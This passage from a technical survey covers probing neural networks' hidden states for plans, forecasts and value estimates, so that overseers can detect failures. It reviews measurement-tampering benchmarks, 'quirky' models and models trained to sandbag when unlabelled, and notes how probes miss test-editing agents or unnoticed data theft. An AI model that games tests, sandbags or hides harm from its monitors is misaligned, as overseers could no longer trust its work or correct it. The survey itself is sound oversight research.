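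These counterexamples show that a method can fail, which matters to people who want a guarantee, but not how often it would fail on real networks. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has since formalized the problem and proved impossibility results, though it also calls for empirical researchers to propose solutions.

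### Probes that read apparent success

A language-model agent has no separate predictor, so the vault example applies to it only if its hidden states contain some kind of forecast. If they do, the tests correspond to the camera. Many studies of code use test results as labels. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), for instance, examines whether hidden states give early signals that code will pass its tests. Test results are reasonable labels when the model cannot change the tests. If an agent can edit them, a probe trained on "tests passed" should give a high score to an edit that removes a test's checks, and that score would be correct according to the probe's labels.

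An overseer can often check later whether a task failed, by running an untouched copy of the tests or by reading reports from users who find bugs the tests missed. The check may take a lot of time or resources, but the overseer can use the result to correct the probe.

Undetected harm may never get a correct label. Suppose an agent copies a customer's password to an outside server and nobody notices. If "no complaint" counts as harmless, this run and every similar one will be labeled harmless, so collecting more data does not help. The probe's AUROC would not reveal the problem because it is computed from the same labels, so flagging the theft would count as a false alarm and lower the score.

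Experimenters who plant faults can label them without relying on anyone to notice them, but they get labels only for the faults they plant. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes 1,217 labelled pairs that researchers made by having a language model insert an error into working programs. They discarded every altered program that still passed the tests, so a probe trained on these pairs would get no examples of errors that the tests miss.

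### Experiments with known answers

Researchers can still study the problem using cases where they know the truth but withhold it from the probe. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) represented the vault in short Python programs. A protector and a robber each run some code, and then three measurements check for the diamond: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, all three checks succeed although the diamond is gone. For example, a rock of the same hardness may have replaced it, while altered code fakes the other two results.

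Roger and colleagues used 5,000 trusted programs, where the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives. They measured how well each method, without access to the true labels, ranked real positives above fake ones. One method relied on failed tampering. When some measurements succeed and others fail, something odd has probably happened, so the researchers trained a probe to recognise those cases and applied it where all the measurements agreed. This method beat simple baselines on three of their four datasets.

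The exception was the dataset closest to a coding agent's work, where no method closed much of the gap to a probe trained on true labels. Its fake positives were wrong functions that passed all their tests, such as an "add" function that doubles its first input and is tested only on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The poor performance may partly reflect a weak model, since even after training it predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77. A wrong function also leaves no trace of a failed tampering attempt for a probe to detect. In all of these experiments, the models read examples that the researchers had prepared and did not tamper with anything themselves.

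Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers to questions they could get right. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. For example, a model might accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them mainly on the hardest quarter with Bob, where a probe could follow either the truth or the model's answer.

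Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, the floor, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, the ceiling. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the questions did not also get harder. This is good evidence that a probe trained on easy, honest cases can behave like the direct translator.

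Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. A high AUROC on Alice's questions did not reliably show which of these a probe followed. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose above-chance performance on the type of question used for training was at least 95% of the best layer's. In the models they compared, the best method's recovered share fell from 76% to 69% when the errors were taught by retraining all the weights instead of making a small adjustment to them.

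They also built a detector that flagged Bob's prompts as unusual, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But every normal prompt contained the same name, Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones and tested detectors on names not used in training. This usually made detection harder. One detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and none worked across all models and tasks.

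### Doing without labels

Since human labels cause the trouble, some researchers tried to find knowledge in hidden states without them. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, gives a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and once with "no" (x⁻). It looks for a probe p that gives the two versions opposite and confident scores, by minimising

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

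Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss does not single out knowledge. Take any feature h of the question that is either 0 or 1, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The left-hand term is then (h − h)² = 0. The right-hand term is also 0, because the smaller of the two scores is always 0. So a probe for any such feature can achieve a loss of 0.

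They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many had learned to tell the two words apart instead. When the prompt included an opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion, which is uncomfortably close to what the human simulator does.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a wider range of methods, including probes trained on easy labelled examples. When a character in the prompt agreed at random with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Altered punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Like the two-number probe above, these methods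 seem to pick up whatever the model represents most strongly.

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as an overseer might expect, no method that learned from those examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained only on statements about which number is larger reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.67 on the 8B version. Nobody could have predicted that difference without labels, and they warn that when labels are unavailable, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it is catastrophic.

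A truth probe may also respond to how plausible a statement is. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this possibility about its own probes. The researchers trained them on plain factual statements, then applied them to plausible falsehoods that people in earlier eras believed. A plan that fools a camera would also produce a plausible falsehood.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) kept the flawed feedback but described the evaluator's weakness to the model during training. Afterwards they told the model that its evaluator was strict. In a small arithmetic test, this cut the rate at which the model accepted wrong answers from 47.9% to 21.6%, although three of the nine trained models barely improved. The experiment measured the models' answers and did not test whether the same approach would improve a probe.

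The most recent test models, from October 2026, are designed to be harder to read. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to deliberately underperform when they think the overseer does not know the answer, and to cooperate otherwise. The models keep their knowledge, and extracting it from the strongest one is much harder than it was with earlier test models. These models cooperate on exactly the questions for which an overseer has labels, so a probe trained on those questions gets no examples of a model withholding an answer.

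## 2024 and 2025: plans and expected states found inside trained networks

Games avoid most of these labelling problems, because a game's record shows what the agent did next and how the board changed. In 2024 and 2025, several groups used games to look for forecasts inside networks that nobody had designed to reveal them. Most chose chess or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Another group searched a language model for TD errors and successor representations.

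### Predicting an agent's next moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much access to an agent's inner computations helps an observer predict its future actions. Their agents played Sokoban with four boxes and four targets. A player can push a box but not pull it, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. The researchers trained four types of agent for 25 million steps each. Two of them use a world model, a network that predicts what the board will look like after an action. For each agent, a separate predictor network received the current board, the action just chosen and part of the agent's computation.

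| Agent | How it chooses an action | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches a world model with a fixed procedure | The line of play it explored most |
| Thinker | Learns for itself how to use a world model | Every line of play it simulated |
| DRC | Has no world model, but plays better with extra computation | Its hidden states |
| IMPALA | Has no world model and shows no sign of planning | Its last convolutional layer |

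The predictor had to get all of the next five actions right. With 50,000 training examples, access to MuZero's plan raised its accuracy from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's plans helped about as much. This is unsurprising because both agents act on their plans. The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA improved accuracy moderately. They might contain a plan, or they might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. Chung and colleagues left this question open.

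Chung and colleagues also tested event prediction by painting a random empty tile blue and having the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA did not help the predictor at all. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignored the blue tile because it had no effect on their reward. Results were better for the explicit planners, probably because the researchers had trained the world models to reproduce the whole board, including the tile.

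The same thing could happen with side effects. If breaking someone else's test never changes a coding agent's reward, its hidden states may contain no forecast of the breakage for a probe to find.

An observer can also predict an agent's behaviour by simulating it, without looking inside the agent. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked better than reading the explicit planners' plans, because the world model was almost exact.

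They then made the world models worse by shrinking them, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the character up to one step from its true position. Predictions of actions generally suffered less when based on an explicit planner's plan than when based on simulation. An agent can still make and follow a plan with a poor world model, but a simulated agent in a poor world model sees boards unlike any it met in training, and may act differently from the real one. Neither approach was consistently more robust for predicting events. They scored predictions only against what happened, although a plan based on a wrong forecast still shows what the agent expects.

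### Plans in a Sokoban network

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a recurrent network with three layers that usually runs three times before each action. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, so each square has its own set of numbers in every layer. Researchers can therefore look up what the network represents about a particular square.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a DRC agent's hidden states to predict two things about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the labels came from the rest of the recorded run. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer, but they did far better than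 probes that read the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

The plans also developed as the network computed. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate even though the board had not changed. This is hard to explain if the hidden states contain only a convenient description of the board.

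In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reported that a probe for box movements predicted moves 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step carries a small penalty. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other runs, and forcing the network to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The network appears to use the time to finish its plan, so a probe that reads the plan too early may find an incomplete one.

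To test whether the network uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. They took the probe's weights w for an answer such as "never" and added them to the hidden state h at a square:

h′ = h + w.

The researchers built 200 levels, each with a short route and a long route. They edited the network's hidden state by adding a vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for an arrow pointing along the long route at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, 90% to 99% of edits to the agent's own path succeeded, as did 56% to 81% of edits to a box's path. Random vectors of similar size succeeded 28% to 34% of the time for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's. The edits worked because the network uses the forecast when it acts, unlike a Q-table agent, whose actions could not have been changed by editing a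 belief map.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test on difficult standard levels, where they tried to redirect the agent at many different steps. They changed the hidden state only as much as necessary to raise the probe's output to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (w / ‖w‖²) · max(0, α − h·w).

On average, 49% of edits to a box's direction had the intended effect. The figure rose to 82.5% when a test counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. Edits that would have trapped a box often failed, and the network usually returned to a better plan once the editing stopped. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7% of the time.

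That 7% is much lower than the 90% to 99% on the hand-built levels, partly because those levels always offered a second workable route. Another reason, according to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, is that the agent's path affects its choices only when it is not pushing a box. They inspected the network's 96 channels by hand and found that it stores its plan in 59 of them, so an observer can read the plan without a probe. For example, high activity at a square in one channel means a box there will go right. Clearing the stored values in the 59 channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network's weights extend each path one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can form.

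The 2024 study also looked for an estimate of how good each plan was, but found none. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. An observer can therefore see where the boxes will go, but not how the network ranks that plan against others. Q-values have the opposite problem. For an overseer worried about a particular outcome, the plan is more useful than the ranking.

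Plans are unusually easy to find in a Sokoban agent because nothing on the board is hidden or random, and researchers can tell from the network's layout where to look. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different design, but they call it an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. The researchers removed the search and kept the policy network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own hidden state.

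In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. They trained a probe to find its target square from the hidden states while the network was choosing the first move. The probe compares the hidden state at the first move's target square, h₁, with the hidden state hᵧ at every square y:

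score(y) = (Uhᵧ)·(Vh₁) + c.

Training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c, and the probe predicts the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

The network also used this information. The researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting hidden state at a single square into a run on the original board. Doing this at the third move's target square in layer 10 was typically enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Doing it at the most influential unrelated square would have lowered the probability to about 37%. The researchers also found a part of layer 12 that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values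 to zero there could lower the probability from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to positions up to seven moves ahead. He found evidence that the network considers several lines of play and that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

These results come from a selected set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. This was a sensible way to find look-ahead, but in every remaining puzzle the best line of play is also the line Leela follows, so the probe could reach 92% accuracy by tracking either one.

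Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the output stage of the chess network Leela to its earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. A probe could still decode the third move of the correct line in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the puzzles that Leela solved. Leela had computed the winning line but played something else, usually a quiet move instead of an attack.

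The researchers traced this to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they edited the hidden states so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela's value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after its own choice in 97% of cases.

A decoded plan can therefore differ from what the agent is about to do. A probe like this might flag a harmful plan that the agent has worked out but will not carry out, or show a safe plan while later layers choose a different action.

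### Temporal-difference errors in a language model

The game-playing networks learned from rewards or from the results of search, so they could be expected to represent the future. Llama 3 70B, an open language model, instead learned to predict text. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether it still computes TD errors when it learns a game from its prompt.

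The first task was a game with two choices. The model picked left or right and saw an apple or an orange, then picked left or right again and received points. The first choice never earned points directly. The prompt contained a written record of all earlier rounds, and the choices in the first seven of the 30 rounds were random. The larger Llama model scored well above chance and often found the best route, while Llama 3 8B did no better than chance. A Q-learning model fitted the larger model's choices better (misfit score 2,729, where lower is better) than a model that considered only immediate rewards (2,864).

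In this game a TD error can be large even when no points arrive. Suppose a Q-learning agent currently values going left at 5. It goes left and sees the apple, from which it expects 9 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, its TD error is

δ = 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 5 = 3.91.

An agent that considers only immediate rewards would expect a reward of 0 from this move and get 0, so it would have no prediction error. A feature that matches δ therefore reflects more than surprise at the latest reward.

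### Sparse autoencoders

Each of Llama's hidden states contains 8,192 numbers, and a single number may help to represent many unrelated concepts. To separate these, Demircan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a list of features f and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

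‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖f‖₁².

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt hidden state. In the right-hand term, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of all the feature activations, so a larger β pushes more of them to zero. Only a few active features then describe each hidden state, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, needs no labels for training. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature represents by comparing it with something they can measure, in this case the TD error of the Q-learning model. Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers, using hidden states from just before each choice. They included versions of the game in which the rewards or the routes changed halfway through, because these changes cause large TD errors.

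The best match was a feature in layer 34, which had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. This accounts for about a third of the variation. The feature was selected from a very large number of candidates, so part of the match may be luck.

Switching the TD feature off gives stronger evidence. When the researchers set it to 0 and rebuilt the hidden state from the remaining features, Llama earned significantly fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not have this effect on its choices, although this is a weak control if that feature was rarely active. When the researchers held the TD feature at −10, features in later layers matched both Q-values and TD errors less closely.

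A TD error measures surprise. It implies that the network has an expectation to compare with events, but it does not show what that expectation is. The features that tracked Q-values, which developed gradually through the layers, come closer to representing an anticipated outcome, but they encode only the expected number of points.

### A grid and a graph

In another experiment, Llama read the record of a Q-learning agent navigating a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the agent's next action. Its predictions improved as it read more, and were better than when the researchers replaced the rewards in the record with random ones, so Llama was using the rewards and not just memorising the agent's habits. The researchers then switched off four features that had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD error. This clearly reduced Llama's accuracy, while switching off control features changed it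 very little.

The last experiment had no rewards and used a graph of 15 words in three communities of five. Each word had four neighbours, and a few links connected the communities. Llama read a random walk of 401 words on the graph and predicted each next word. Since all four neighbours were equally likely, the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%.

A successor representation of this graph contains more than the list of neighbours. From a word at the edge of a community, the walk is as likely to cross into the next community as to go to any one neighbour in its own, but over many steps it will visit the neighbours in its own community more often than the word across the boundary. Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with a successor representation and with a table of next-step probabilities. The best correlations were 0.62 for the successor representation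 and 0.49 for the table. The gap was much larger for the corresponding error signals, with 0.60 for the TD error that trains a successor representation and 0.18 for surprise at the next word.

Switching off the feature in layer 64 that best matched this TD error lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. It also made the three communities less distinct in the next layer's hidden states.

### Llama's own future or a pattern in the prompt

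These experiments give good evidence that Llama can learn the structure of a process from its prompt, including what tends to follow over several steps. They give much weaker evidence that it anticipates the results of its own actions. In the grid experiment, the values and TD errors belonged to another agent, whose moves Llama was predicting. In the graph experiment, the next word was random, so no agent was choosing actions.

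None of the three experiments looked for a feature representing the state that Llama expected its own choice to lead to. Llama made its own choices only in the game with the apple and the orange, where the researchers looked for values and TD errors.

Researchers also disagree about what Llama's behaviour on the graph task shows. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, used a similar task and found that a model's hidden states came to mirror the layout of the graph. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a part of a transformer that copies earlier pairs of words, so if B followed A before, it predicts B when A appears again. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the graph, so copying is enough to predict a valid next word.

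The closer match with the successor representation seems to count against simple copying, but it may not require a forecast either. For a random walk with next-step probabilities T, the successor representation is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

where I is the identity matrix. A network that mixed each word's hidden state with those of its neighbours, layer after layer, could produce a similar sum without predicting anything.

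*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) proposes a way to tell copying from learning the graph. Induction circuits collect counts in the same way whatever the graph's shape, so copying alone does not explain why a model would need disproportionately more text before settling on the denser of two graphs.

A model that has learned the graph may still be unable to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models whose hidden states matched the graph. The models reliably gave a valid next word when they had to continue the walk immediately. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although their hidden states matched the graph just as well. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it can be decoded but the model does not use it for its response.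 The drop from 24.3% to 18.9% suggests that Llama's features were not inert for predicting the next word, but it does not show that Llama could use them to choose an action.

An experimenter could test this with the apple-and-orange game by giving Llama the same record of earlier rounds twice. In one version Llama would make the next choices itself, and in the other it would predict a player who always makes the worst choice after seeing the fruit. The game's structure is the same in both versions, but going left has a different expected outcome in each. A feature for the outcome Llama anticipates from its own choices should therefore differ between the versions, while a feature for the game's structure should stay the same. Later work has moved closer to the model's own behaviour. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats every token the model writes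 as an action and uses TD learning to train a probe for the value of what it has written so far.

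## Early 2026: value probes in language models

A value probe uses a model's hidden states to estimate how likely the model is to succeed. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, reports that less than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state are enough for this estimate, and that a model is much worse at mathematics without them. Other researchers trained simpler probes on the hidden state before the answer begins, and used them to choose which model should answer a question or to skip the answer altogether.

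### An answer as a series of actions

When a language model answers a maths question, its state is the question plus everything it has written so far, and its action is the next token. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value of an unfinished answer is therefore the chance that the model will finish it correctly:

V(s) = P(final answer is correct | question and text so far).

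An experimenter can estimate the value of a partial answer by having the model finish it many times. If 30 of 100 continuations are correct, the value is about 0.3.

A model could write good answers without computing this number anywhere. Xu and colleagues give a reason to look for it from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In this idealised setting, the best policy satisfies

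log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ.

The temperature τ sets the weight given to variety, and V(s) includes the variety bonus. Because the formula ties each token's probability to value, a capable model might represent value internally.

Suppose two next tokens have action values of 0.8 and 0.6, and τ is 0.1. The model picks the better token 88% of the time. It would do the same if the values were 0.3 and 0.1, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between Q and V. The formula is therefore a good reason to expect a model to represent which next token is better, but a weaker reason to expect it to represent its overall chance of success. Xu and colleagues present the argument as motivation, not proof.

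### Training and pruning the probe

Their value probe is a small network with two layers. It takes the hidden state at one layer of the language model, passes it through 1,024 intermediate units, and outputs one number. Training minimises the squared TD errors over the whole answer:

loss = Σₜ [γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)]² + [r − V(s_T)]².

Each estimate should match the next, and the last should match the reward r. The discount factor γ is 0.99999, so discounting has little effect. Xu and colleagues argue that a probe trained directly on the final reward could rely on fixed features of the question, while TD learning makes the estimates consistent from step to step. But in most of their tests, they read the probe at the end of the prompt, where only the question is available.

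To find out how much of the hidden state the probe needs, the researchers ranked the numbers in it, which they call neurons, by the total size of the probe's weights on each. They removed the lowest-ranked neurons and measured the AUROC again. It barely changed even when less than 1% of the neurons remained, and they called the remaining ones value neurons. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1% of the hidden state is about 36 of 3,584 neurons. The probe therefore needs only a few neurons to perform about as well, but the others may contain the same information.

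The probe performed moderately, with an average AUROC of 0.67 before the answer began, across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone reached 0.62, and asking the model for its confidence reached 0.52. For the smallest model, question length scored higher than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The comparison slightly favours the value neurons because it uses the best pruning level for each result.

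The probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8 at the last token of the finished answer, on a different set of maths problems. The hidden state can reflect the whole solution by then, so the probe is evaluating an answer more than predicting one.

### Switching off the value neurons

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time and tested the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The unmodified model's accuracy was 75.2%.

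| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Neurons from a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

The next-token control used the same kind of probe and the same pruning, but its probe learned to predict the next token instead of reward. Wanda is a standard method for deciding which parts of a network matter, based on the sizes of weights and activations.

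The model clearly needs these neurons for maths, but this doesn't show that it needs them because they estimate success. A person who lost all sense of how well a calculation was going could still do arithmetic, so an accuracy of 1.2% looks more like a sign of general damage to the model than the loss of a success estimate.

Switching off the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. To test for general damage, the researchers also tried two benchmarks of factual recall. Accuracy on these changed little, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

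This is useful evidence, but the ablation harmed maths least at layer 2. General damage could also produce this pattern, because recalling a fact takes far fewer steps than solving a problem. If the damage caused a fatal mistake in 2% of steps, a one-step answer would avoid such a mistake 98% of the time, but a 40-step solution only 45%. A better control would be a long task that depends little on judging progress, such as copying out a long table.

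Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sampled answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activations, whose removal can disrupt everything a network does. They tested four methods of finding such unusual parts of the network. Removing the parts found by the most harmful method lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points in layer 2, compared with 38.2 points for the value neurons. This makes overlap a less likely explanation, but they still list it as unresolved.

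They also compared the value neurons of a base model with those of two models that other developers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. When each set contained 1% of the neurons, each pair of sets shared 28% to 29% of their combined members, against 0.5% by chance. So if these neurons represent value, the representation probably existed before reinforcement learning. But neurons with large activations could also stay in the same place through further training, so the overlap does not remove the confound.

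### Dopamine neurons

In animals, dopamine neurons respond to the difference between expected and actual reward, much like a TD error. Xu and colleagues looked for a counterpart by dividing each answer into paragraphs and sampling several independent continuations from the end of every paragraph. The share of correct continuations gave an estimate V̂ of the value at that point. The change from one paragraph to the next was the label for a second probe:

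δₜ = γV̂(sₜ) − V̂(sₜ₋₁).

For example, if 3 of 10 continuations are correct before a paragraph and 8 of 10 are correct after it, δ is about 0.5. The researchers kept only paragraphs where the change was larger than 0.3 in either direction. They pruned this probe in the same way and called the remaining neurons dopamine neurons.

One of them, neuron 1517 in layer 5, had peaks where the model found a key step and a trough where it made a mistake, though these are selected examples. Averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the labels was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The labels measure how the real chance of success changed, which may differ from how surprised the model was.

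The probe was still useful for guiding a search. At each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted δ. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% for picking at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. An overseer could use the same scores to find the paragraph where an answer probably went wrong.

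### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Several groups have trained simpler probes to predict success from the question alone. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe on a model's hidden state after it had read a question to predict whether its answer would be correct. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) note that this method worked well for factual questions but gave an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K. They trained linear probes on labelled successes and failures, and asked whose difficulty the probes measure.

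The problems came from American school maths competitions, and each had two labels. Human difficulty came from the results of students who took the competitions. Model difficulty was the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. Separate probes predicted each label from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between predictions and labels. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI with three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

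| Model | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The hidden states reveal how hard people find a problem much more clearly than how hard the model will find it. Part of the gap may come from noisy labels, because the researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B only five times per problem. But there is also a gap for the Qwen model, which they ran 50 times.

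The two labels measure different things. At every reasoning level, the probe for model difficulty predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. With more reasoning, the model also wrote longer answers to problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so an overseer who treated a long answer as a sign of likely failure would often be wrong.

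More reasoning made success harder to predict. On three maths benchmarks, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 86.6% at the low reasoning setting to 92.0% at the high one, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because more of the reasoning that determines the outcome happens after the probe takes its reading. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, so the hidden states still held some information that the linear probe missed. However, the nonlinear probe was much worse than the linear one at predicting success rates.

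Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to decide which of five model configurations should answer each question. For question x, their router picks the configuration i with the highest

p̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ(x) is the predicted chance of success, ĉᵢ is the average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.1, the cheap model costs 0.1 and the expensive one costs 1. If their chances are 0.85 and 0.92, the scores are 0.84 and 0.82, so the cheap model answers. If their chances are 0.4 and 0.8, the scores are 0.39 and 0.70, and the expensive one answers. On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the best configuration's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a harder competition with only 30 problems, the saving was 37%.

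A measure of difficulty is enough for routing, but not for reading a model's expectation of its own success. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the average failure rate of five other models predicted a model's failures with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model's own hidden states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, for predictions made before the answer began, four simple measures of difficulty transferred better than every hidden-state probe.

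### Comparing next tokens

One way to remove the question's difficulty is to compare different continuations of the same partial answer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, stopped models at points where they were unusually uncertain about the next token. They took every token t with a probability of at least 1%, added it to the text x, and sampled 128 continuations. The share of correct answers gave the token's value v(x, t), from which they subtracted the average over all the candidate tokens:

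Δv(x, t) = v(x, t) − average of v(x, t′) over all candidates t′.

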